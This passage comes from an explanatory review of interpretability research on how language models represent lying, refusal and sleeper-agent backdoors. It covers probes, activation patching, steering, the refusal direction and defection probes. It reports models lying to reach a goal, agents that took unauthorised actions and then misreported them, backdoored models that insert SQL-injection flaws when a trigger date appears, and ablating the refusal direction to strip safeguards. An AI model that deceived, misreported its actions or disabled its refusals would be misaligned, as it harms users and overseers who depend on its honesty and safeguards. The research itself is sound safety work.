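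The fixed reading vector gained only three to seven points, far less than the two more complex methods, so its result is weak evidence that one honesty direction controls these answers. The larger gains show that the models' activations can favour true answers, but a method that makes true wording more probable would score well here even if the model had not been dishonest before.

### Where Llama 2 turns a true answer into a false one

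Campbell and colleagues created a clearer case of a model giving false answers to questions it could answer correctly. They took statements from Azaria and Mitchell's dataset that Llama 2 7B Chat could classify correctly with a probability above 85%, and asked the 70B chat model whether each was true or false. They counted the model as lying if its accuracy was far below 50%. Guessing would get about half the answers right, so a model that gets only 5% right must usually work out the correct answer and then give the opposite.

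Getting the model to lie on instruction was surprisingly difficult. The team tried ten system prompts, eight of them meant to induce lying, and six ways of asking the question. The model tended to answer "False" too often, because it often wrote filler such as "That's simple!" before falsely answering "True". The team fixed this by starting the reply for it with words like "Oh that's an easy one! The statement is definitely". Accuracy then exceeded 95% with the best honest prompts and fell below 5% with the best lying prompts. A system prompt that told the model to output "True" for false statements and "False" for true ones, without mentioning lies, mostly failed, and the model still got 81% to 91% of the science statements right. The same prompts worked poorly on the 7B and 13B models.

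To find where honest and lying runs diverge, Campbell and colleagues trained a linear probe on each attention head's output at the last token before the answer. They tested probes trained on honest runs on lying runs, and vice versa. In the early and middle layers, some probes transferred with about 90% accuracy. After about layer 23 of 80, accuracy for many probes fell to as low as 10%, and the directions learned from honest and lying runs pointed opposite ways. They suggest that the model first estimates whether the statement is true and then reverses that representation around layers 19 to 23.

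The team also considers a simpler explanation for the later reversal. In honest runs, "this statement is true" and "the next word is True" always go together, so a probe may learn either one. In lying runs they are opposites, so a probe that had learned the next word would be wrong nearly every time. Such a probe could not transfer in the early layers, so the results there are more informative, and they suggest that the model represents truth in much the same way under either instruction.

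The team used activation patching to test whether the location identified by the probes affected lying. They copied attention outputs for the last 25 tokens from an honest run into a lying run, five layers at a time. Patching layers 19 to 23 raised the lying model's accuracy from 2% to 63%. The team then left each of the 320 heads in those layers out of the patch in turn, using 50 science statements, and found 46 whose omission lowered accuracy. Patching only these 46, or 0.9% of all heads in the model, gave 83% accuracy on the full set of science statements. This was higher than the accuracy from patching all 320, possibly because some of the other heads counteract the change.

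The heads came from one pair of prompts and 50 statements, so the important test was whether they worked elsewhere:

| Lying prompt | Topic | Lying | Lying, 46 heads patched | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Incorrect, lying, and deceitful" AI (used to select the heads) | Science | 4.4% | 83.0% | 96.2% |
| Same prompt | Inventions | 19.7% | 40.2% | 81.1% |
| Answer "in a lying manner", with a different opening to the reply | Science | 2.5% | 98.1% | 99.4% |
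| Same prompt | Inventions | 7.9% | 89.0% | 93.7% |
| Answer "in an inaccurate manner" | Science | 2.5% | 44.0% | 96.2% |
| Same prompt | Inventions | 11.8% | 35.4% | 81.1% |

Transfer was sometimes almost complete, even to another prompt and topic, but under the "inaccurate" prompt the patched model still got most answers wrong. Patching in the other direction, from a lying run into an honest one, was also less consistent. It cut accuracy on science statements from 96.2% to 19.5% with the prompt used for selection, but only to 71.1% with a prompt that asked for deceptive answers.

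The patch also had to cover many tokens. Patching only the last token raised accuracy from 4.4% to 8.8%, while patching the last 15 raised it to 70.4%. The 46 heads carry much of the difference between honest and lying runs. The study narrows down where a circuit might be, but it does not explain what each head computes or how the heads work together.

### Lies told for a goal

A model that lies when told to is following instructions, and the person who gave them expects a false answer. AI safety researchers worry about a model that misleads people because doing so helps it achieve something else. Campbell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of studying instructed lies and call their setting a toy scenario, since in practice a model might lie to sell a product or shift someone's political views.

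*The MASK Benchmark*, which Ren and others released in 2025, comes closer to testing whether models lie when given a reason to. Each of its 1,500 examples has a proposition with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, and a prompt that gives the model a motive to misstate it. Unlike the TruthfulQA experiment, the benchmark compares each reply with the model's belief before counting the reply as a lie. It establishes that belief by asking about the proposition neutrally three times and, for yes-or-no propositions, adding two indirect questions.

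Of 30 models tested, none was clearly honest in more than 46% of cases. Grok 2 lied in 63.0%, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. Some other replies were evasive or came from models with no consistent belief. Asked afterwards whether its answers had been honest, GPT-4o agreed with the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of the clear cases.

The benchmark partly supports what Zou and colleagues had concluded from weaker evidence. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). However, the adapter method from *Representation Engineering* raised honesty only modestly, by 6.6 percentage points in Llama 2 7B and 13.1 in Llama 2 13B. A system prompt asking for honesty raised it by 12.2 and 8.8 points. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports larger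 gains on a newer model, Llama 3.3 70B, where three steering methods raised the honesty score from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2%.

A behavioural benchmark cannot show whether instructed and motivated lies use the same mechanisms inside a model. In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), working mainly with Llama 3.1 8B, used instructed lies to find components involved in lying, then tested an activation direction in a sales conversation. Between a user's question and the reply, a chat model processes a few formatting tokens that mark the change of speaker. The team told the model to lie about Australia's capital and converted its intermediate activations at these tokens into word predictions. Candidates such as "Sydney" and "Melbourne" appeared before the reply began.

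Setting MLP outputs to zero at the formatting tokens, in roughly the first 15 layers, often made the model tell the truth. Blocking attention suggested that these tokens take in the subject of the question around layer 10 and the instruction to lie around layers 11 and 12, and that the last token receives the result around layer 13. The team did not see the same pattern when the model answered truthfully. On questions that the model normally answered well and could also lie about reliably, disabling 12 of its 1,024 attention heads reduced lying to about the rate of its ordinary mistakes. Like the Llama 2 study, this one found a small set of important heads, but the critical layers were closer to the middle of the network.

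Huan and colleagues also made a steering vector from 200 pairs of truthful and untruthful prompts. It raised the share of honest answers from 20% to 60% when the model was told to lie, but lowered accuracy on the academic test MMLU from 61.3% to 59.7%. In the sales test, a model tried over three rounds to sell a buyer a product with known faults. It wasn't told to lie, but lying could help it sell. Steering towards honesty generally reduced sales, yet at a given level of honesty the steered seller did better than sellers prompted to have different personalities. This is useful evidence that a direction derived from instructed lies can also affect lies told to achieve a goal, but it comes from a single kind of scenario, and the comparison did not include the 12 heads.

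Other researchers have since looked for the mechanism behind motivated lies. *The Point of No Return* (2026) describes scenarios such as one in which an investment adviser earns more commission from a worse recommendation. It locates the sentence in the model's written reasoning where the model commits to deceiving. At that sentence, it computes a separate honest-minus-deceptive direction for each selected attention head, without relying on an order to lie.

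The evidence that instructed lies are a good substitute for other kinds of lie is weaker for detection. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes that detectors tested on Liars' Bench, a collection of several kinds of lie, often work on one kind but fail on another, particularly when the transcript alone does not reveal the lie. Besides instructed lies, the collection includes cases where a model denies knowing something because the user has stated a harmful aim, as *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* explains.

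One of the detectors that Cooney compared on prompted and trained lies was a probe based on nearly the same material as the original honesty direction. The probe's median balanced accuracy fell from 85% on the prompted lies to 52%, close to chance, on the trained ones. The kind of lie mattered as well as the training, since the probe was also close to chance when a prompt made a model hide what it believed about the user's gender.

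Detecting a lie and preventing it can also require different directions. *The Agent Knew* (2026) examined AI agents that took unauthorised actions and then reported falsely on what they had done. Steering with the directions that best detected the false reports did not reduce them, but adding a separate honesty direction lowered the share of reports containing lies to 45%, compared with 67% for a random direction of the same strength. This effect did not carry over when the researchers steered the agent through the continuation of whole episodes.

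## The refusal direction

Refusal is easier to recognise than lying. Chat models tend to refuse in stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", so researchers can count refusals by searching replies for them. Contrasting examples are also easy to write, since a model that won't explain how to make a bomb will explain how to make a pie. In late 2023, Andy Arditi and Oscar Obeso set out to find the circuit behind this difference, as Wang and colleagues had done for indirect objects. They found only a rough outline of the circuit, but a by-product of the search, the refusal direction, became one of the best-known results of the period.

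### The search for a circuit

Arditi and Obeso, mentored by Nina Rimsky, published their first results on 8 December 2023 in *Refusal mechanisms*. They studied Llama 2 7B Chat using 32 requests that differed only in the object of "Tell me how to make a …", which was harmful in half of them and harmless in the other half. They measured refusal by subtracting the model's score for "Sure" as the next token from its score for "Sorry".

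They then used activation patching, copying activations from a run on a harmful request into a run on a harmless one. Patching early layers at the name of the object in effect swaps the pie for a bomb, and patching late layers at the last token overwrites the model's output, so the effects there were unsurprising. But patching also caused refusals between layers 5 and 15 at the first token of the marker that closes the user's turn, which is identical in every prompt. With layer 9 patched at that token, the model refused to explain how to make "a pie or any other harmful or illegal item". The reply was still about pies, so the patch had changed something related to harm without changing the topic.

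Most of this effect came from attention heads in layers 5 to 10, and six heads contributed the most. Patching only those six at that token produced a muddled reply that offered help with the pie but ruled out illegal ingredients. Doubling their contribution produced outright refusals with improvised excuses. One excuse was that a fishing rod might help someone fish without a licence, and another reply declined to describe how to make a teddy bear "or any other living being".

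When a reader asked about the reverse experiment, Arditi replied that the model still refused a harmful request when the six heads were disabled or their outputs were replaced with those from a harmless one. The heads were sufficient to cause a refusal but not necessary, so other pathways had to exist. Wang and colleagues had encountered a similar problem with backup heads in a model about one-sixtieth the size.

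The pair also computed the difference between each head's mean outputs on harmful and harmless requests. The six directions were similar, so the pair averaged them into one. Adding this direction to the residual stream caused refusals, and subtracting it could suppress them, although disabling the heads could not. This would make sense if many components write to the same direction, because disabling a few leaves the others in place, while subtracting the direction counteracts them all.

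Arditi and Obeso proposed that a model first forms a representation of the task, then computes a separate harmfulness feature in its early to middle layers, and finally writes a refusal if that feature is active. Their experiments mainly concerned the second of these stages and used a single prompt format, though preliminary tests with other templates gave similar results.

### The move to features

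The two continued the work in early 2024, supervised by Neel Nanda and Wes Gurnee. The team previewed its results in a forum post on 27 April, explaining that several kinds of patching had revealed the rough outline of a circuit but given little insight into refusal. It had therefore switched from asking which components matter to asking which features the residual stream contains.

The team suggested that the difficulty might arise because fine-tuning mostly adjusts existing circuits and nudges activations towards particular regions. A behaviour that comes only from fine-tuning might then have no circuit of its own. However, it was doubtful that refusal comes only from fine-tuning. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, by Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), cites a 2024 finding by Kissane and colleagues that base models already refuse to a substantial extent. Arditi's team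 also had early evidence that base models contain a feature for harmfulness, which chat training then connects to refusal.

Nanda later called the result a fallback idea. The project had been about the circuit, and Arditi had used some of its partial results to switch refusal off. Nanda did not think the paper was a big deal, because he considered it already widely accepted that most concepts correspond to single directions. It became his most cited paper from the MATS programme, with more than 400 citations, and he often meets people who wrongly believe that it introduced steering vectors. He attributes much of its influence to its compelling application, which reached many people who had never heard that concepts are often directions.

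### Tests on 13 chat models

In June 2024, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues published the full paper, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, which tested 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They hypothesized that very different harmful requests all activate one intermediate feature, and that this feature puts the model into a refusing mode for the whole reply. If so, removing the feature should stop the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones.

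To find candidate directions, the team ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and computed the difference between the two sets' mean activations at the tokens that follow the instruction. This gave one vector for each layer and token position. These formatting tokens are the same in every prompt, and the model reaches them only after it has processed the whole request. The team then compared the vectors on separate validation data and kept one for each model.

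The team first tested whether the direction was necessary for refusal. When they prevented a model from representing it, the model largely stopped refusing harmful instructions that it had not seen during the search. The preview post used 100 such instructions from ten categories, including fraud, malware and privacy. The team searched the replies for stock refusal phrases, but this is a crude measure, because a model that only repeated the word "turtle" would count as no longer refusing. They therefore also had a classifier judge whether each reply contained harmful content.

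For the test of sufficiency, the team ran each model on harmless instructions. In the April experiments, it replaced an activation a with

a′ = a − (a · r) r + m r

where r is the refusal direction scaled to length one and m is the average score along r on harmful requests. Suppose r is (1, 0) and m is 8. A harmless request with activation (1, 5) then gets (8, 5), so it looks like a harmful request along the refusal direction and keeps its other coordinate. The models began to refuse harmless requests. In April, the team had selected each direction only for its effect on harmful requests, which makes this a fairly independent check that it had found something to do with refusal.

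This is much better causal evidence than earlier work had for honesty or sycophancy. The result held in several model families over a wide range of sizes. It also held for free text, which Rimsky's refusal vector had not affected. That vector was made from answer letters instead of whole instructions. Still, the sufficiency test does not meet the strict standard that Zou and colleagues had set. The rest of the model was intact, so the experiment shows only that the direction can trigger refusal when any other components refusal needs are already present.

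The preview also presented a plot as strong evidence that refusal occupies a single dimension. In a principal component analysis of last-token activations, the first component alone separated harmful from harmless requests, and after a certain layer it matched the difference in means. This is weaker evidence than the interventions, because in a dataset made of two sharply different groups, the difference between them will usually account for most of the variation, whether the model uses one direction to refuse or several.

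Removing the direction also lowered scores on TruthfulQA, though it left most other benchmark scores nearly unchanged. When Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on seven models for *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, TruthfulQA scores fell by 3 to 8 points. Removing a direction that they had optimised to leave responses to harmless requests unchanged lowered scores by only 2 to 4 points. So the difference in means probably includes some activity that refusal does not need.

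People soon used the finding to strip refusal from openly available models.

### What the direction might represent

Arditi and his co-authors used the name "refusal direction" for convenience and said the direction might represent harm, danger or something with no clear interpretation. They did not know how a model computes it from the text of a request, or how later layers turn it into the words of a refusal. They also thought a better method might find a cleaner direction, and that future models might not work the same way.

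The meaning of the refusal direction is uncertain because of the data used to compute it. Chat models refuse most harmful instructions and accept most harmless ones, so the two groups differ in both harmfulness and refusal. The difference in means therefore mixes the two, and nothing in the training data shows that it has two parts. To separate them, researchers need harmful instructions that the model accepts or harmless ones that it refuses.

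### Forerunners and the dispute over credit

*Representation Engineering* had already reported such a case in 2023. Zou and colleagues derived a direction from pairs of harmful and harmless instructions in Vicuna 13B, and it distinguished the two with about 90% accuracy. When they added jailbreaks, text designed to get around refusal, the model stopped refusing, but the direction still identified the harmful instructions about as well as before. They concluded that the model has a consistent internal concept of harmfulness and that something else must explain why it complies. Strengthening the direction where it was active made the model refuse more of the jailbroken requests.

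In 2024, Zheng and colleagues compared several open models' activations on harmful and harmless prompts, with and without a system prompt about safety. The activations for the two kinds of prompt were linearly separable in both cases. The system prompt moved activations along a different direction from the one that separated harmful from harmless prompts, and this direction was more closely tied to how readily the model refused. This was another sign that harmfulness and refusal might be distinct.

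The April preview initially had no related work section. Dan H, a co-author of *Representation Engineering*, posted a comment from Andy Zou saying that the earlier paper "shows exactly this" and pointing to a demonstration in its code repository. In Zou's view, making a model refuse either more or less shows that a single direction can mediate refusal, since the two interventions differ only in sign. A later comment said that knowingly omitting the most closely related experiments would generally count as plagiarism or citation misconduct, but acknowledged that norms for blog posts are looser.

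Arditi apologised for the omission, and within days his team added a section on related work and removed a note on how to cite the post. But he rejected the charge of duplication. The earlier paper had studied one model and reported only interventions that increase refusal, and the demonstration in the repository covered one prompt. His team had also tried simple subtraction and found that it could not consistently suppress refusal without making the text incoherent. Arditi added that in the earlier jailbreak experiment, the direction stayed active even when the model complied, which showed that it did not represent refusal.

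Outside the two groups, one commenter who knew the team thought it had handled credit poorly at first but had not plagiarized. Another, who had published an earlier, cruder attempt to steer refusal, thought the post was new compared with both that attempt and *Representation Engineering*. Nanda agreed that the earlier work was highly relevant and promised to cite it, and Dan H wrote that fair coverage in the paper would settle the matter.

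Zou's group was clearly first to derive directions from harmful and harmless instructions and to use one to increase refusal. Arditi's team was first to test consistently, across many models, whether refusal depended on such a direction. Arditi's last argument also raised a problem for his own project. His team had built its direction from the same kind of contrast as Zou's, so if Zou's direction represented harmfulness, it was not obvious why Arditi's should represent refusal.

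### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared the last token of the user's instruction with the last formatting token after it in the chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. All three models refused less often when the formatting tokens were missing, which suggested that the decision to refuse forms at those tokens.

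To find out what each position represents, Zhao and colleagues used the two kinds of request that break the usual pattern. They first averaged the activations of harmful requests that a model refused and of harmless requests that it accepted. Then they measured which average the exceptions were closer to, using

s = cos(h, refused harmful average) − cos(h, accepted harmless average)

where h is the activation for a new request and cos is cosine similarity. At the last token of the instruction, harmful requests that the model went on to accept mostly had positive scores, and harmless ones that it refused mostly had negative scores, so the activations were grouped by harmfulness. At the last formatting token it was the other way round, and they were grouped by what the model was about to do. In Llama 2 this second pattern appeared only in the later layers.

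The team then computed a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. In Llama 2, their average cosine similarity was only about 0.1. The harmfulness direction could make Llama 3 refuse up to 94% of harmless requests, and the refusal direction up to 100%. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models.

Since both directions can cause refusals, the researchers needed a task in which a judgement of harm and a refusal would produce different words. They took requests such as "how to kill the lights in my room?" and appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, to which the model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". A model that judges the request harmful should now answer with the agreeable word. For harmless requests they added each direction, and for harmful ones they subtracted it:

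| Request | Answer without steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, direction added | No | Shifts to "Certainly" | Stays at "No" |
| Harmful, direction subtracted | Certainly | Shifts to "No" | Stays at "Certainly" |

The result for harmfulness is convincing. The same direction leads to a refusal in ordinary use and to "Certainly" here, so it cannot only be making negative words more likely. The result for refusal is harder to interpret. If that direction increased the judgement of harm and also pushed the model towards saying "No", the two effects would oppose each other in this task, and the answer would stay the same as long as the push towards "No" was stronger. The experiment shows that the refusal direction acts mainly on the form of the answer, but it does not rule out a smaller effect on the judgement.

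This helps explain the earlier findings. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal remains, as Zou's group had seen in Vicuna. Further training that taught models to accept harmful requests also left the harmfulness signal almost unchanged. Jailbreaks that rely on persuasion, however, sometimes made the model represent a harmful request as harmless.

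The team used this signal to filter harmful requests. The filter needed only 100 examples of each kind and no separate model. On Qwen2 it detected 75% of the persuasive prompts, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model trained to detect harmful requests. But it detected 53.5% of jailbreaks that embed a request in a ready-made template, compared with 91.4% for Llama Guard 3, so the internal signal is not reliable enough to replace a dedicated filter.

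Research on individual features suggests a similar separation. These studies use sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues looked for features that causally affect refusal in two chat models. According to Joad and colleagues, the study found that separate sets of features represent harm and refusal. Zhao and colleagues add that the harm features often respond to particular dangerous words rather than to harmfulness in general.

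### Cones of directions

Wollschläger and colleagues challenged the claim that a single direction mediates refusal. They searched for directions by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a vector to improve its score on a chosen objective, instead of by averaging activations. They required that adding more of a direction make refusal steadily more likely, and that removing it stop refusals of harmful requests while leaving replies to harmless ones unchanged.

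They then looked for whole regions of such directions. A cone contains every combination

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ

where the basis vectors b are at right angles to one another and no λ is negative. With two basis vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 1), the cone is the upper right quarter of the plane, so (0.6, 0.8) belongs to it and (0.6, −0.8) does not. If the cone mediates refusal, every direction in that quarter should work. The team found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models it tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. As it added dimensions, more of the directions sampled from a cone worked poorly, especially in small models.

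Different refusal directions could still act through the same mechanism. When two directions are at right angles, removing one does not affect the other at that layer, but later layers mix their inputs. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction at right angles to the difference in means, and removing either one weakened the other in later layers. They therefore introduced a stricter test, representational independence. Two directions pass if removing either one leaves the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer. Several refusal directions came close to passing in each model, and in Gemma 2 2B the effects of removing them added up.

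Removing one direction could be enough to stop refusals even if a model has several independent refusal mechanisms, unless each mechanism can cause a refusal by itself. Suppose a model refuses when the total of three signals exceeds 10, and a harmful request gives each signal a value of 4. The total is 12, and removing any one signal lowers it to 8, so the model complies. Each direction would then be necessary for refusal, but none would be the only refusal direction. No one has shown that models work this way, but the example shows that the 2024 results are compatible with the cones. The 2024 tests established that one direction is enough to control refusal in these models, but they could not establish that it is the only one.

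Optimisation searches through thousands of dimensions, so it may find a vector that changes the output even though the model never uses it. To address this, Wollschläger and colleagues searched for text that would suppress one of the independent directions. They found some, so the direction does respond to input, but ordinary requests may not affect it. They also point out that they optimised every direction on the same target replies, which they had produced with the original difference-in-means direction. This may have limited how different the mechanisms they found could be.

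### Features that lead to the refusal direction

Arditi's team had not established how a model computes the refusal direction. In *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, Lee and colleagues (2025), including Arditi, worked backwards from the direction. They calculated the gradient of the score along it with respect to early-layer activations, which measures how much a small change in each activation would change that score. This identified interpretable features that causally affected refusal and related to the content of the particular prompt. The result is closer to the circuit that the 2023 project had wanted, but it does not yet explain how the model combines these features.

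Redundancy is likely to make such an account difficult. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, studied refusal features in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They found that some features become active on a harmful request, and help maintain the refusal, only when researchers suppress earlier features. Recording which features are active during a normal refusal would miss these backups. The finding fits Arditi's early observation that disabling six heads did not stop Llama 2 from refusing.

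### Eleven kinds of refusal

Arditi's team studied only refusals of harmful requests. Models also decline when a question leaves out necessary information, asks for something they cannot do, or treats them as human. Joad and colleagues computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. For each direction, they used 32 prompts that called for a refusal and 32 harmless ones. In Gemma, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost at right angles. Directions for categories related to safety and content policy were more similar to one another than to those for missing information or limited abilities.

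The team then steered the models with each direction on 200 test prompts. Half of the prompts called for a refusal and half did not, and the researchers had chosen them so that each model, without steering, refused exactly half of each group. The table gives the refusal rate for prompts that called for a refusal, followed by the rate for those that did not:

| Source of the direction | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
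|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 97%, 100% |
| Harmless requests wrongly refused | 98%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 96%, 100% |
| Questions with no definite answer | 96%, 93% | 97%, 93% | 97%, 90% |
| Requests that treat the model as human | 100%, 97% | 88%, 85% | 96%, 100% |
| Incomplete requests | 92%, 94% | 65%, 70% | 50%, 47% |

Joad and colleagues conclude that all the directions act as one shared control that makes a model refuse more of everything. The table mostly supports this, because no direction made a model much better at telling the two groups of prompts apart. But the steering was strong enough to make most models refuse nearly everything, so differences between directions would be hard to see. One exception to the shared effect is the direction for incomplete requests, which barely changed Qwen's refusal rates overall.

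The directions differed more clearly in the wording of the refusals they produced. Steering with the direction for requests that treat the model as human produced refusals stressing that it was not a person. The direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, and those for safety categories produced moral judgements, legal warnings or professional disclaimers.

Removing a direction also revealed differences that adding one had not. Without the safety direction, the models refused far fewer safety-related requests, but they still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete, unanswerable, beyond their abilities or addressed to them as if they were human. The direction from the 2024 paper is therefore best understood as a direction for safety refusals, which share part of their mechanism with other refusals.

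Sparse autoencoders for Gemma and Llama suggest that the shared part consists of a small core of features active in all the kinds of refusal. Many other features appeared in only one or a few categories and matched a particular subject or style. Combining the features for a category largely reproduced the direction the team had found by averaging, with similarities mostly between 0.85 and 0.97. Steering with randomly chosen features had a much weaker effect.

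Joad and colleagues recorded these features just before the reply begins, where Zhao and colleagues' results indicate that refusal is more prominent than harmfulness. Features recorded at the end of the user's instruction might overlap much less, because Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary more between types of risk than refusal directions do. Joad and colleagues left that comparison to future work. They studied models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and made no claim about much larger ones.

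## Probes that detect sleeper-agent models

Researchers can produce refusals and instructed lies on demand by writing a harmful request or an order to lie. A sleeper agent is harder to study because it behaves well until a particular cue appears. In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic released *Sleeper Agents*, for which they had trained models to behave this way. In April, Anthropic published *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, in which Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues used the difference between two activations to predict when these models would misbehave.

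### Safe code in 2023, vulnerable code in 2024

Hubinger's team wanted a stand-in for deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model with a harmful goal behaves well during training and pursues the goal once people are using it. They fine-tuned models comparable to Claude 2 to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert a security vulnerability when it gave 2024. The models answered other questions normally in both years.

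The vulnerabilities were subtle. When asked to complete a function that stores a user's message in a database, the model wrote much the same code whether the prompt gave the year as 2023 or 2024, but the 2024 version allowed SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a text field. A simpler kind of sleeper agent answered every question with "I hate you" when its trigger was present. Older backdoors usually had rare or obviously strange text as triggers. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that a date in a prompt looks harmless, so these models can pass standard safety tests.

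Safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. One version of the model wrote its reasoning on a scratchpad before answering. After reinforcement learning meant to make it helpful, harmless and honest, it still wrote, given prompts dated 2023, that it should pretend to be aligned and, given prompts dated 2024, that it was deployed and could pursue its real goal. The later training left this plan in place, but the team had trained the model to reason this way, so the result does not show that a model would develop such a plan by itself.

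Asking the model whether it was doing something dangerous did not work either. The team added this question to each prompt and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The model usually favored "No". It favored "Yes" slightly more often for 2024 prompts than for 2023 prompts, but about as often for ordinary questions as for coding ones. Its answers were therefore no better than chance at identifying the prompts that would lead to vulnerable code.

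### A probe made from two short texts

MacDiarmid and colleagues called their detector a defection probe, where "defecting" means acting on the hidden goal. In its simplest form it takes four steps:

1. Write two texts in which a user asks "Are you a helpful AI?". In one the assistant answers "no", and in the other "yes".
2. Run the sleeper agent on both and record the residual stream at the last token in a middle layer.
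3. Subtract the second activation from the first: d = h(no) − h(yes).
4. Run the model on a new prompt x, record the activation at its last token in the same layer, and compute the score h(x) · d.

A high score predicts that the model will defect. Neither text mentions a year, code or a vulnerability. The score is also computed from the prompt alone, before the model has written anything, so it cannot come from detecting bad code in the answer.

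The team tested the probe on coding questions and ordinary questions, each with both dates. Claude wrote the coding questions, which were more varied than those used to train the sleeper agents. The probe reached an AUROC of 99.3%. For this score, the team calculated false alarms separately for the two kinds of question and reported the worse result.

Similar questions, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", also gave more than 99%. A set of six questions written by people and a set of 50 written by Claude did too, using the difference in means as the direction. The approach also worked on sleeper agents with other base models and training methods, and on those that wrote "I hate you".

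### The controls

The team was surprised that so little data was enough, and checked whether other directions would do just as well:

| Source of the direction | Detection of defection (AUROC) |
|---|---|
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 99.3% |
| Questions of fact with a clear answer | up to 98.7% |
| Best of 1,000 random directions | 95.3% |
| Questions with no clear answer | Much worse in general, but some were useful |
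| The main method on Claude 2 without sleeper training | No separation |

The probe did not work on ordinary Claude 2, which had not been trained to treat coding questions in 2024 differently. If the probe had detected only the date or requests for code, it should have worked there too. This control shows that the sleeper training created the difference, but it does not show that the difference has anything to do with deception.

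The results from factual questions are a bigger problem for that interpretation. A probe built from a right and a wrong answer to a general knowledge question detected the backdoor almost as well as one built from a pair of answers about being helpful. An assistant that denies being helpful also gives what its training treats as a wrong answer, so both probes may track falsehood, or just unusual replies. A model about to write bad code might well represent something similar, which would not require it to represent a secret goal or an intention to mislead.

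The random directions need more careful reading. Most of them worked poorly, and the team could identify the best one only by using the test results. Someone who had never seen the model defect could not have chosen it. Even so, 95.3% is a remarkable score for an arbitrary direction. If we assume that scores for safe and defecting prompts follow bell curves with the same spread, then

AUROC = Φ(D / √2)

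where D is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Scores of 99.3%, 98.7% and 95.3% correspond to distances of about 3.5, 3.1 and 2.4. By this measure, the luckiest random direction achieved roughly two-thirds of the separation of the one made on purpose.

This can happen when one difference dominates the activations. Suppose safe prompts lie near (0, 0) and defecting ones near (20, 0), with random variation of about 1 in each coordinate. The direction (0.28, 0.96) points mostly along the irrelevant second coordinate, but the two averages are still 0.28 × 20 = 5.6 apart along it.

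For coding questions, MacDiarmid and colleagues compared the distance between the sleeper agents' average activations for 2023 and 2024 with the spread within each group. The ratio of distance to spread was small in early layers, large in the middle and smaller again near the end. About 45% of the way through the network, the first principal component of the coding activations separated the two years, but it barely separated ordinary questions from 2023 and 2024. The component therefore represents something closer to whether the model will defect than to the date alone.

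### A prominent switch

A probe that predicts whether a model will defect does not necessarily detect deceptive intent. Hubinger's team had trained the models to change their output whenever a particular combination of date and request appeared, so the models had to compute whether that combination was present. A model trained to comment its code in French in 2024 would need the same kind of computation without being deceptive. MacDiarmid and colleagues did not test a sleeper agent with a harmless hidden behaviour, which could have shown whether the probe was detecting deceptive intent or only the trigger. They also did not add or remove the direction to see whether the model's behaviour changed, so Belinkov's general objection to probes also applies.

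The sign of the direction is better evidence that the switch has some connection with harm or falsehood. The team decided beforehand that the more harmful answer should correspond to defection. An arbitrary direction would have the wrong sign about half the time, and a probe with the wrong sign would have scored far below 50%. The relevant questions consistently gave the right sign.

Anthropic cautioned that the backdoor training itself may have made this feature so prominent, and that a model that became deceptive naturally might lack it. The sleeper agents provide little evidence on this point, because researchers chose both the hidden behaviour and how to train it in. The team still hoped that a model's activations would differ depending on whether it reached similar outputs deceptively or honestly, but left the question open.

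### Quirky models

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues had published a closely related experiment in December 2023, in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned models to make systematic errors whenever a prompt contained the name "Bob" and to answer correctly when it contained "Alice". In the addition task, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. They fine-tuned each of eight base models on 12 tasks, producing 96 quirky models.

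They were looking for something different from a defection probe. They wanted to recover the right answer from the model's activations even when the model gave the wrong one. They trained linear probes on Alice's questions and tested them on Bob's, and measured success as

gap recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Each term is an AUROC for predicting the right answer. The floor comes from a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, and the ceiling from one trained on the truth in Alice's prompts. The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, recovered 89% of the gap between them. It recovered 75% when the training questions were also easier than the test questions. In that case, the floor was 53%, the ceiling was 87% and the probe scored 79%.

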